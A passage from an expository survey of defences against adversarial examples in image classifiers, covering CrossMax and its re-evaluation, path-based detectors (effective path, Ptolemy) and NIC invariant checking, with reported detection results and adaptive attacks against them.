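The last part is a rule called CrossMax, which combines these scores. A plain average would let an attacker win by fooling one layer so strongly that its score outweighs all the others. CrossMax borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so no single extreme value sets the result. If Z_ij is layer i's score for class j, the rule has three steps:

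1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so its favourite class has 0.
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score, across the layers, from all the scores for that class.
3. Give each class its k-th highest value across the layers, with k = 3, and predict the class with the largest result.

Here is an invented example for an altered cat, in which the attack has fooled the last two of five layers:

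| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted | Truck, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 20 | −20 | −18 | 0 |
| Result | 2.4 (mean) | 1.4 (mean) | 5.0 (mean) | 0 (third highest) | −1 (third highest) | −2 (third highest) |

The average gives "truck" because of the 20 in the last layer, while CrossMax gives "cat". Raising the 20 to 200 would not change the CrossMax result.

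### Why the early layers should survive an attack

The defence depends on enough layers still giving the correct label after an attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of a ResNet152 on CIFAR-10, using a budget of 8/255, and found that the accuracy of probes on its inner layers fell only slightly, except in the very last layers. They then attacked the probes one at a time. Attacks on an early layer mostly left the middle and late layers correct, and attacks on middle or late layers also had mostly local effects. They call this adversarial layer de-correlation, and suggest that disagreement between layers could also be used to detect that someone has tampered with an image.

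This is compatible with the guide-image attack, in which a match at the first layer carries through to all the others because the attack copies an entire representation. By contrast, a linear probe combines the activations with one set of weights, so an attacker can push the representation across the probe's boundary while leaving intact much of what the later layers use.

The experiment also did not test attacks on several layers at once. Each attack targeted a single layer, so the results show only that fooling one layer does not automatically fool the rest. An attacker who knew about the defence would target many layers together.

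### The original results

Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still labels correctly under attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured it with AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, in the version for models with random components. Their own models in the table are ResNet152 networks, and every figure is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input alone | 41.4% | 25.0% |
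| With CrossMax over the layers | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| CrossMax over three such models | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best earlier model on the public leaderboard | 73.7% | 42.7% |

Without adversarial training, the method came close to the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-10 and beat the best one on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so each could be off by about eight points.

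Fort and Lakshminarayanan found further support for the claim when they started from a blank image and changed it without limit to raise the score of one class. The resulting image looked like that class to a person, as often happens with robust models, whereas ordinary networks usually produce something like noise. This suggested that an attack could follow the gradients without trouble. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tried different versions of CrossMax and concluded that the rule was very unlikely to be masking gradients by accident.

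### The re-evaluation

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that two parts of the defence hid the gradients.

One obstacle to an attack was the network's randomness. Every pass adds different noise, so the loss changes even when the image stays the same. Plots of the loss around an image showed many sharp spikes, which disappeared when the noise was kept fixed. An attack can smooth out the spikes by averaging the gradient over many passes.

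CrossMax was the other. In the example above, truck's result comes from layer 1, and a slightly higher truck score at layer 2 or 3 would not affect it. The gradient therefore gives an attacker no information about most of the layers. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which depends on every layer, and attacking that version easily lowered its accuracy. To test whether CrossMax had provided real robustness or only obstructed the attack, they gave the resulting images to the original model, with CrossMax in place. The images fooled it more often than images made by attacking it directly.

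They had also checked whether the original evaluation was strong enough to find adversarial examples that were certain to exist. They retrained the last layer so that every test image had a differently labelled image within the budget, then ran the original attack. It found one for only 60% of the images.

The table shows how robust accuracy fell as they improved the attack. They trained the models with the code Fort and Lakshminarayanan released, tested 100 images from each dataset and averaged ten runs. The budget was again 8/255.

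| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

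Even plain PGD was a more effective attack than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps helped it handle the noise. Removing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The final robust accuracy of 10.9% is far below the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached with adversarial training in 2017 against their own strongest attacks.

These tests cover one network with CrossMax over its layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger combinations behind the 72% and 78% figures, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack them. Those models rely on the same randomness and rule, so their AutoAttack scores are also doubtful.

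Zhang and colleagues accept that the gradients produce images that people can recognise, but reply that this does not make a model robust. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but low robustness under adaptive attack.

### An error in the first attack

The figures above come from a corrected version. In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr had reported that their attack reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack, which ran in up to 20 rounds, mistakenly measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The change grew from about 8/255 after one round to 24/255 after three, and could reach 160/255.

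Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake. They also added results from Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had been testing the defence separately. To avoid a similar error, the corrected paper's attack saves the finished images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original data and the defence.

Fort also ran an attack that stayed within the budget, against a stronger model with probes on all 54 layers. He reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is much closer to Zhang and colleagues' 13.6% than to the original 48%, although the models were different.

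Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people chose "road" for an altered house and "mountain" for an altered sea, as the model had. Papernot and McDaniel made a similar case for deep k-nearest neighbours with a grid of ambiguous digits. Fort's evidence is even weaker than theirs, because two selected images cannot show how often this happens, and he does not report what the audience would have said about the originals. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the changes in their own adversarial images resembled the new class and others did not.

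A high AutoAttack score also overstated robustness in a later case. Boytsov et al. (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a randomised ensemble, mainly to expose weaknesses in AutoAttack. The ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack suite, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack with the same budget of 8/255.

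## Effective path and Ptolemy: tracing the neurons behind a prediction

The defences described so far work with whole layers. Path-consistency checks look instead at the individual neurons and connections that led to a label.

### From program traces to routing paths

The idea of an effective path comes from path profiling in software engineering. A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a branch, and the program executes different sequences of blocks for different inputs. Path profiling records these sequences to show which parts of the program run most often. Qiu and colleagues apply the same technique to a neural network, treating neurons as the blocks and weighted connections as the jumps between them.

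The analogy is loose. A program runs some blocks and skips the rest, so its path is unambiguous, but a network computes every neuron for every image. Defining a network's path therefore requires a criterion for how much a neuron must contribute to be included. Much of the difference between the systems below is in the criterion they use.

In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, left it to an optimiser. A convolutional layer's output consists of channels, each of which holds one learned filter's response at every position in the image. They multiply each channel by a number λ, called a control gate, and for each image they look for gates that solve

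minimise L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ|λ|, with every λ ≥ 0.

Here f(x) is the full network's list of class probabilities, f(x; Λ) is the list it gives with the gates in place, and L measures the difference between them. The second term pushes gates towards zero. The search starts with every gate at 1, runs for 30 steps and keeps the best set of gates that leaves the label unchanged. The channels whose gates stay above zero form the critical data routing path.

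On VGG16 with ImageNet photographs, an average path contained 13.5% of the channels. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of path channels with the largest gates (0.13% of all channels), accuracy fell by 34 points from 70.8%.

They then compared the gates of adversarial images with those of the originals. The two sets were similar in the early layers and diverged in later layers, where the adversarial images' gates resembled those of the attacker's class. A classifier trained to tell real from adversarial gates had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the type of classifier and the number of training images.

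All the attacks in that test aimed at a specific wrong class, which Wang and colleagues picked at random. They left out attacks that accept any wrong label because these usually end in a class similar to the original. When an attack changed the label from tabby cat to tiger cat, the paths of the two classes overlapped so much that the divergence was hard to see. Leaving out such attacks is a serious gap in testing a detector, since an attacker who only wants an error will often cause a mix-up between similar classes.

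In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) found that the 2018 method can select neurons that played no part in the network's original answer. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from one active neuron and −5 from another. Its total is −2, so it outputs zero. If the optimiser switches off the neuron sending −5, the total becomes 3 and the receiving neuron becomes active. The optimiser may then keep it as critical. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, about 8% of the neurons in the top tenth selected by the 2018 method had been inactive for the original image. Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by how much they contribute to the output.

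### Extracting an effective path

Qiu and colleagues had already based their method on contributions rather than learned gates, for other reasons. Learning the gates took 106 seconds per image on AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, and 406 seconds on ResNet-50. The gates are also continuous numbers, so there is no obvious way to merge the paths of many images into one path for a class.

Their method, effective path, needs no optimisation. It starts at the output neuron for the predicted label and works backwards:

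1. Multiply each input to the neuron by the weight of its connection. This product is the input's contribution to the neuron's value.
2. Rank the contributions and keep the smallest number of inputs that together supply at least a share θ of the value.
3. Add the inputs and their connections to the path.
4. Repeat the procedure for every neuron just added, until it reaches the first layer.

If n_k is the output of input neuron k and w_kp is the weight of its connection to neuron p, the second step finds the smallest set K for which

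Σ_{k∈K} n_k · w_kp ≥ θ · n_p.

Suppose the output neuron has a value of 10 and its four inputs contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1. With θ = 0.6, the kept inputs must contribute at least 6. The largest contributes only 4, but the two largest contribute 7 together, so the path keeps those two.

The next round treats each of the two neurons as an output. If the first keeps connections from neurons P and Q, and the second keeps connections from Q and R, the layer below contributes three neurons and four connections. Q is counted once, although it supports both neurons above.

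Other kinds of layer need small adjustments. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small window of the layer below, so the ranking covers just that window. When a layer takes the maximum of several inputs, the path keeps the largest. In a ResNet, some connections skip layers, so the path at the lower layer includes every neuron reached either through the skip connection or through the layers it skips.

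The path leaves out neurons with an activation of zero, because they contribute nothing. It also leaves out inputs that lower a neuron's value. A network may label an altered 4 as a 9 partly because evidence against "9" has disappeared, and a list of the neurons that supported "9" will not show this directly.

The share rule is also unaffected by scale. If all four contributions in the example double, the neuron's value doubles to 20, the target rises to 12, and the same two inputs still reach it. An effective path therefore records which inputs mattered most relative to the others, but not how strongly they were active.

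### Class paths and similarity

An effective path is a list of yes-or-no entries, so paths are easy to merge. The defender extracts a path from every correctly classified training image of a class, and the union of these paths is the class path. With θ = 0.5, even the union over the whole training set contained only 13.8% of the connections in LeNet (a small network for digits), 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4.

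The score for a new image is the share of its own connections that also lie on the class path of its predicted label. If S is the image's set of connections and C is the class path's, the similarity is

J = |S ∩ C| / |S|.

In an invented example, an unaltered image of a 9 has 20 connections on its path, and 19 of them lie on the class path for 9. Its similarity is 19/20, or 0.95. An altered image of a 4 that the network labels 9 also has 20 connections on its path, but only 13 lie on the class path for 9, so its similarity is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector would accept the first image and reject the second.

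The denominator counts only the image's own connections because a class path is far larger than any single image's path. If the class path had 2,000 connections, dividing by all the distinct connections in the two paths would give the real 9 a score of 19/2,001, or less than 0.01. As a side effect, the score drops when an image uses connections that the class never uses, but not when it fails to use those that most images of the class rely on.

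Taking a union also means that one odd training image is enough to add a connection to the class path permanently. That connection counts as much as one that every image uses.

The score can separate the classes only if their paths differ. To compare two class paths, Qiu and colleagues divide the number of connections the paths share by the number of distinct connections in either, a measure called the Jaccard coefficient. The average across LeNet's ten digits was about 0.5. The digit 1, with its simple shape, averaged 0.35 with the others, while 5 and 8 had the highest overlap at 0.6.

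If two equally large class paths have the average coefficient of 0.5, each shares two thirds of its connections with the other. An image whose connections all came from the class path for 4 could therefore score about 0.67 against the class path for 9, even if the attacker did nothing to raise the score. For 5 and 8, the score would be 0.75. A detector has to distinguish such scores from those of ordinary images, which on LeNet are almost all close to 1.

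### From similarity to a detector

On larger networks, Qiu and colleagues compute the similarity separately for each layer. They also trace a second path, which starts from the network's second-choice label. When an attack turns a cat into a dog, "cat" often remains the second choice, so the second path fits its class unusually well. An ordinary image's second choice has no such history, and its second path fits less well. The detector combines both signals:

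joint similarity = Σ ω_l J_l − Σ ω′_l J′_l,

where J_l is the similarity of the first path at layer l, J′_l is that of the second path, and the weights ω are zero or positive. A low total suggests an attack.

The second signal relies on the attacker leaving the true label in second place. CW with a margin of zero usually does, but an attacker who knows about the check can put a different label second.

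The defender learns the weights from examples of attacks. Qiu and colleagues pooled adversarial images from all their attacks, trained on 10% of them and tested on the rest. All the attacks were oblivious. The table gives AUCs for the weighted sum. The first row for each network covers attacks in which any wrong label counts as success.

| Network and data | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Any wrong label | 0.92–0.95 |
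| AlexNet, ImageNet | Any wrong label | 0.85–0.86 |
| | CW aimed at a chosen label | 0.94 |
| | Printed-style patch, at half the image's scale | 0.90 |
| | Unrecognisable images | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Any wrong label | 0.88–0.89 |

BIM was an exception on ImageNet, with an AUC of 0.82, and was also among the hardest attacks for deep k-nearest neighbours to detect. The higher score against the targeted version of CW is consistent with Wang and colleagues' decision to test only targeted attacks. Reaching a particular class usually takes a larger change to the input, which makes the attack easier to detect.

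Against attacks that accept any wrong label, effective path with the weighted sum did better than critical data routing paths, even when the routing paths used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Routing paths did better only against patches and random images, and only when both methods used the weighted sum.

Qiu and colleagues say that the defence needs no knowledge of a specific attack. Its weights come from attack images, but another experiment supports a weaker version of the claim. When they added attacks to the training set one at a time, the detector did well on the attacks not yet added. About 100 training images were enough for the weighted sum on AlexNet, and about 400 on ResNet-50.

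Most of the useful evidence came from layers near the output. On AlexNet, tracing the last three layers gave nearly the same AUC as tracing all eight for every type of input except random images, which needed a fourth layer. On ResNet-50, ten layers were enough. Tracing fewer layers cut the time per image from 1.43 to 0.43 seconds on AlexNet and from 68 to 0.83 seconds on ResNet-50.

### An outside test

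*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares effective path with its own detector. It uses a third-party implementation of effective path, so some differences from the original results may come from the code. The attacks were again oblivious. Each cell gives the AUC, then the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects 5% of ordinary images.

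| Network and data | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.93 (64%) | 0.84 (36%) | 0.96 (77%) |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 (45%) | 0.95 (71%) | 0.95 (78%) |
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 0.73 (8%) | 0.79 (29%) | 0.87 (39%) |
| VGG16, SVHN | 0.92 (68%) | 0.84 (50%) | 0.98 (97%) |
| ResNet20, SVHN | 0.91 (61%) | 0.81 (44%) | 0.89 (52%) |

The MNIST figures for FGSM and CW are close to the original ones. Elsewhere the results vary widely between networks, and the detection rates are less encouraging than the AUCs. On ResNet44, for example, a detector with an AUC of 0.87 against CW missed 61% of the attacks.

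Zhao and colleagues also tested the detector on fooling images, which are meaningless images that a network labels with high confidence. On all five networks the AUC was between 0.42 and 0.54, no better than chance, and the detector caught 8% of the images on LeNet and 3% or fewer on the others. They explain that the method starts from the predicted label and keeps whatever supports it. If the network is as confident about a meaningless image as about a real one, the two paths may look the same. These results conflict with the AUC of 0.91 that Qiu and colleagues measured for unrecognisable images on AlexNet, though the images, networks and code all differed.

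One of their comparisons suggests how much information a path loses by recording only whether each neuron is on it. They took neurons from the class paths, recorded how strongly each was active, and gave these values to a classifier that learns the normal range for each class. On ResNet44, this raised the detection rate for FGSM from 8% to nearly 100%, and for fooling images from almost zero to 100%. These inputs evidently activated neurons on the path at unusual strengths. Against CW, the detection rate fell from 39% to 33%.

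Profiling was also slow. Zhao and colleagues needed 24 seconds to extract one path from ResNet44, so building the class paths from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take two weeks.

### What Ptolemy changes

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) designed *Ptolemy* to make the check fast enough to run on every input. It combines a simpler detector with a compiler and a design for extra circuits on a chip that runs neural networks. Four of the five researchers had worked on effective path.

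Ptolemy stores a path as a bitmask, a string with one bit per neuron that is 1 if the neuron is on the path. Building a class path then takes only a bitwise OR of the training images' masks, and new training images can be added in the same way. The similarity between an image's mask P and a class mask C is

S = ‖P & C‖₁ / ‖P‖₁,

the number of 1s that the two have in common divided by the number of 1s in P. This is the earlier score with neurons in place of connections. A random forest of 100 trees then decides whether to accept the image. On AlexNet it takes about 2,000 operations, a negligible amount beside the network's own.

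Gan and colleagues found that a class path grows little after about 100 images. On AlexNet, the paths of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes had an average similarity of 36%, and no two of the 1,000 classes exceeded 44%. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are broad and partly similar, the average was 61%.

The costly part is choosing the neurons, and Ptolemy lets the defender simplify it in three ways.

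Backward extraction cannot start until the network has produced a label. Forward extraction picks the most active neurons in each layer as soon as that layer finishes, while the chip is already computing the next one, which hides much of the delay. However, the resulting path consists of strongly active neurons whether or not they contributed to the predicted label. The label is used only at the end, to choose which class path to compare with.

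The share rule, which Gan and colleagues call a cumulative threshold, has to store and sort the contributions. An absolute threshold keeps every contribution above a fixed size φ, which takes one comparison and one bit of storage for each. It also retains some information about the contributions' strength. If contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 all fall by half, the share rule with θ = 0.6 still keeps the first two inputs, whereas an absolute threshold of 2.5 keeps the first two before the change and none afterwards.

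The defender doesn't have to trace every layer. On AlexNet, tracing the last three layers with the backward share rule gave almost the same detection score as tracing all eight and took about an eleventh of the time.

The hardware design adds sorting circuits and memory to the chip and slightly modifies its arithmetic units, which together increase the chip's area by 5.2%. The compiler reorders the work so that sorting and adding overlap. Fewer than 5% of the contributions are needed later, so the compiler can have the chip recompute those instead of storing them all. Gan and colleagues estimated speed and energy with a detailed simulation of the chip.

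### Detection scores and running time

According to their description of the metrics, the "accuracy" Gan and colleagues report for their detector is AUC, not the share of images it judges correctly. It is normally averaged over five oblivious attacks: FGSM, BIM, CW, DeepFool and JSMA, which changes only a few pixels. An accuracy of 0.94 therefore doesn't show how many ordinary images the detector would reject at a given threshold.

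These are the results for the backward share rule with different values of θ. The time and energy are multiples of what AlexNet needs to classify an image.

| θ | Time | Energy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7× | 2.9× | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 12.3× | 7.7× | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 25.7× | 15.6× | 0.91 |

A low θ leaves out neurons that help tell the classes apart, while a high θ includes so many that the class paths begin to overlap, and takes twice as long. Qiu and colleagues had found almost no change between θ values of 0.5 and 1 on AlexNet, but they tested this only with the CW attack.

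The four main versions of Ptolemy differ far more in speed than in how well they detect adversarial examples. The table gives each version's running time as a multiple of ordinary inference time.

| Version | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, share rule | 12.3× | 195.4× |
| Backward, absolute threshold in the first half of the network and share rule in the second | 1.7× | 47.3× |
| Backward, absolute threshold | 1.2× | 3.2× |
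| Forward, absolute threshold | 1.02× | 2.1× |

Ptolemy's first version had the highest AUC, and the last added 2.1% to AlexNet's running time. On AlexNet, the three backward versions had AUCs up to 0.02 higher than effective path's, while the forward version's was 0.03 lower. On ResNet18, every version's AUC was either higher than effective path's or within 0.01 of it. Ptolemy's improvement over effective path is therefore almost entirely in speed.

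The reported overhead of about 2% applies to one version on one fairly shallow network. ResNet18 has more layers and a larger share of important neurons, so even the fastest version doubled the network's running time. The backward share rule's overhead rises steeply because the rule has to sort contributions for each important neuron in turn.

### The adaptive attack

Gan and colleagues also claim that Ptolemy withstands attackers who know exactly how it works. To test this, they needed a surrogate loss, because a path has no useful gradient. They tried several and chose the most effective, which rewards matching the activations of a genuine image.

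The attacker starts with an image x and picks a training image x_t from another class at random. Writing z_i for the activations at layer i, the attack uses PGD to solve

minimise Σ_i ‖z_i(x + δ) − z_i(x_t)‖²,

with no limit on the size of the change δ. It does this for five guide images from five different classes and keeps the result with the smallest loss.

Gan and colleagues ran the attack on AlexNet against the slowest and fastest versions of Ptolemy, varying how many layers the attack tried to match. With three layers, the altered images were easier to detect than those from ordinary attacks. The AUC fell as the attack covered more layers, and with all eight it was lower than for the five oblivious attacks. The detector still identified most of the altered images, and Gan and colleagues concluded that Ptolemy can defend effectively against adaptive attacks.

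Every altered image fooled the classifier. The mean squared change was 0.007 and the largest was 0.035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared change of 0.007 means a typical change of about 0.084 per colour value, or 21 steps out of 255. The common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8 steps. The distortion is therefore well above what most attacks in this literature are allowed, though Gan and colleagues describe it as very low.

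Tests of Ptolemy showed no strong link between detection and how much the paths of the original and target classes overlap. This is encouraging because an earlier method, critical data routing paths, had failed on similar classes.

### Why detection does not settle the question

If the attack had matched the guide's activations exactly, the altered image would have had the same path as the guide. Provided the network had classified the guide correctly, that path would already be part of the class path, so the altered image's similarity would be 1 and no path check could reject it. The detector caught these images because the optimiser had left some mismatch in the activations, so the result depends on how far the optimiser fell short as well as on how good the detector is.

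Gan and colleagues acknowledge that matching every activation is sufficient but not necessary to match the path. As with deep k-nearest neighbours, copying one guide image is much stricter than the check requires. They report that important neurons generally make up less than 5% of a network, so most of the loss concerns neurons that are not on the path. The attacker also does not need to reproduce the guide's path, because the altered image's path only has to lie mostly within the class path, which combines the paths of many images.

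A small loss does not even guarantee a similar path. Suppose a guide's four inputs to a neuron are 4, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, every weight is 1 and θ is 0.6. The first two inputs supply 6.1 of the total of 10, so the path keeps them. Now compare two altered images:

| | Inputs | Loss | Inputs on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | 4, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | – | First and second |
| Altered image A | 4, 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.02 | First and third |
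| Altered image B | 8, 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 | 28.02 | First and second |

The attack would score A much better than B, although only B has the guide's path. The same problem affects the choice among five results. Gan and colleagues kept the image with the smallest loss, but an attacker who knows the detector can run all five through it and submit the one with the highest similarity. If each image independently had a 20% chance of being accepted, at least one of the five would be accepted 67% of the time.

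The attack's lack of a distortion budget creates a further difficulty. Gan and colleagues cite advice that an unbounded attack should be judged by the distortion it needs, since it should always succeed. They count fooling the classifier as success, and the attack did this every time. But an attack on Ptolemy succeeds only if the detector accepts the wrong label, and this attack did not continue until that happened. They also plotted the detection score against distortion, and the score fell only slightly as distortion grew. The plot covers only the images the attack produced, so it does not show the smallest change that would defeat both the classifier and the detector.

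They also tried a limited brute-force search for images that satisfy the real path constraint, but the images it found no longer looked like the originals. They suggest that a smarter search, such as simulated annealing, might do better, and leave it to future work.

An attacker has another option between copying all the activations and searching blindly. With an absolute threshold on activations, a neuron joins the path when its activation a_i exceeds φ. A sigmoid can turn this step into a slope, as Sitawarin and Wagner did for the neighbour count, and the attacker can add up the result over the neurons that lie outside the target's class path C:

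s(x′) = Σ_{i∉C} σ(a_i(x′) − φ).

This sum falls as neurons that would look out of place become less active, and it does not depend on how closely the other neurons' activations match those of any particular image. The attacker could minimise it together with the classifier's loss for the wrong label. We don't know whether this would defeat Ptolemy, but the attack would target the quantity that the detector measures.

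### Tests by others

No independent team appears to have published an attack on effective path or Ptolemy. The only adaptive result for either system comes from Ptolemy's own designers, and Qiu and colleagues tested no adaptive attack on effective path. Outsiders have had the means to try, because the project's public code repository, Ptolemy-DL, includes trained networks, class paths and the code that generates the adaptive attacks on AlexNet.

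The closest evidence concerns a different detector, Dense Layer Analysis, which trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the activations in a classifier's fully connected layers. Its designers reported high detection rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reduced both the classifier's accuracy and the detection rate to zero, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 and a threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary images. Because this detector is itself a neural network, an attacker can follow its gradient. Ptolemy's path is harder to differentiate, so an attack on it would be harder to design, but a good one might still succeed.

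## From neuron invariants to graphs of a whole inference

Effective path and Ptolemy record which neurons supported a label, but they mostly ignore how strongly each neuron was active. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *NIC*, built a detector that checks both. Its name stands for neural-network invariant checking. (The lead author, Shiqing Ma, is not the Ma who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality as a way to study adversarial examples.)

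An invariant is a condition that should hold every time a program runs. A programmer might require that a function's input is never negative, or that only two particular lines of code call it. An attacker who corrupts the program's data breaks the first rule, and one who hijacks the order of execution breaks the second. Ma and colleagues argue that attacks on neural networks work in the same two ways. Some give a layer unusual activation values, while others leave a layer's values looking ordinary but make them activate an unusual set of neurons in the next layer.

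Nobody can write down exact rules of this kind for a trained network, so NIC learns approximate ones from ordinary inputs.

### Value and provenance invariants

A value invariant describes the usual activations of one layer. The defender runs the training inputs through the network, collects the layer's activations and fits a one-class support vector machine to them, which learns a boundary around examples of a single kind. For a new input, the support vector machine gives the probability that the layer's activations belong with those from the training inputs.

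A provenance invariant describes how one layer's state usually leads to the next. The obvious approach would be to fit the same kind of model to the activations of both layers together. However, one layer in Ma and colleagues' tests had 802,816 neurons, and data with that many dimensions are too sparse to give a reliable boundary. NIC therefore reduces each layer to a short list of class probabilities:

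1. Copy the network from the input up to layer l and freeze its weights.
2. Attach a new softmax layer with one output per class, and train only this layer to predict the label.
3. Do the same for layer l + 1.
4. Run each training input through both of these shortened networks and join the two lists of probabilities.
5. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the joined lists.

On CIFAR-10 the joined list has 20 numbers, however large the two layers are.

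Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a network that tells birds, bats and dogs apart. An early layer detects features such as wings, fur and teeth, and the next detects whether the animal has two wings or four legs. An image can reasonably look like a bat at the early layer and a bird at the next, because both have two wings, but a change from dog to bird would be suspicious. Katzir and Elovici's score for a sequence of labels treats both changes alike, while a provenance invariant can be trained to distinguish them.

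A network with R hidden layers has R value invariants and R − 1 provenance invariants, or 2R − 1 in total (*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, 2024). The small digit network, with two hidden layers, would need three. A final one-class support vector machine uses all the invariants' probabilities to accept or reject the input.

The defender can train NIC without adversarial examples, unlike the detectors based on local intrinsic dimensionality or Mahalanobis distance. The invariants also don't directly use the predicted label. If an attacker alters a 4 so that the network labels it 9, NIC rejects the image only if the activations in some layer, or the step between some layers, are unusual for images in general. An image whose activations resemble those of a real 9 from the first hidden layer onwards would pass.

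### What NIC detected

Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet or photographs of faces. They used 11 attacks and 100 adversarial images per attack for each network. Besides the usual gradient-based attacks, they tried changes that imitate dirt on a camera lens, altered lighting or a small patch stuck over part of the image. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

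| Dataset | Gradient-based attacks caught | Ordinary images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 2.5–3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91–100% | 3.8–4.2% |
| ImageNet | 89–100% | 7.2–14.6% |

DeepFool, which makes very small changes, was the hardest attack to catch on both colour datasets. NIC caught every dirt, lighting and patch attack, although on one ImageNet network it also rejected 15.9% of ordinary images. NIC added less than 10% to the running time of the smaller networks and 18–28% to that of the ImageNet networks.

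Ma and colleagues also tested each kind of invariant alone to see whether both were necessary. These are the detection rates on CIFAR-10. CW-ℓ0 is a version of CW that changes as few pixels as possible.

| Attack | Value only | Provenance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| BIM | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 78% | 69% | 91% |
| CW-ℓ0 | 63% | 98% | 98% |
| JSMA | 58% | 94% | 94% |
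| Ordinary images rejected | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

FGSM and BIM change almost every pixel slightly, which shifts the activations of a whole early layer. CW-ℓ0 and JSMA change a few pixels a lot, so most activations in a layer stay normal, but the few abnormal ones can activate the wrong neurons in later layers. This is good evidence that the two invariants measure different things. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that adding activation strengths to a path check greatly improved its detection of FGSM.

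A test on face recognition illustrates a provenance invariant. The attacker had tampered with the network so that it would identify anyone whose photograph carried a certain patch as the actor A.J. Buckley. On ordinary photographs, a confident identification at layer 17 almost always carries over to layer 18. For a patched photograph of another actor, Mark Pellegrino, the shortened network for layer 17 gave Pellegrino a probability of 0.87, but at layer 18 Buckley had a probability of 0.93.

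Detection on MNIST depended heavily on the shape of the learned boundary. NIC's curved boundary caught every attack, while a straight one caught fewer than half of the images from every attack except the lighting change. A one-class detector based on the five nearest neighbours caught at most 26% of the images from any attack.

### NIC's own adaptive test

Ma and colleagues expected that an attacker with full knowledge could fool NIC, so they added randomness to make this harder. Before fitting the invariants, the defender scales the activations by random amounts and rounds them. Repeating this with different scalings gives several detectors. In the adaptive test, three of these detectors voted on each image.

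The attack was based on CW and counted any wrong label as a success. It searched for a mislabelled image whose pixels, activations in every hidden layer, and class probabilities from every shortened network were close to those of the original image. Because rounding removes the gradient, the attack began with a random search for an image that the detector accepted.

A constant sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the label. When Ma and colleagues kept this constant between 0.001 and 1,000,000, the attack failed on every image. Without that limit, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

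They argue that NIC still makes attacks harder. The attacks changed MNIST images by a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.98, compared with 2.80 for an earlier detector called feature squeezing, which checks whether the output changes when an image is simplified. On CIFAR-10 the mean was 2.76. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 13 steps out of 255 for each colour value, more than the usual limit of 8. Creating an adversarial image on a desktop computer took about one second with no detector, 420 seconds with one and 1,200 seconds with three. People could no longer recognise many of the images made to get past a single detector.

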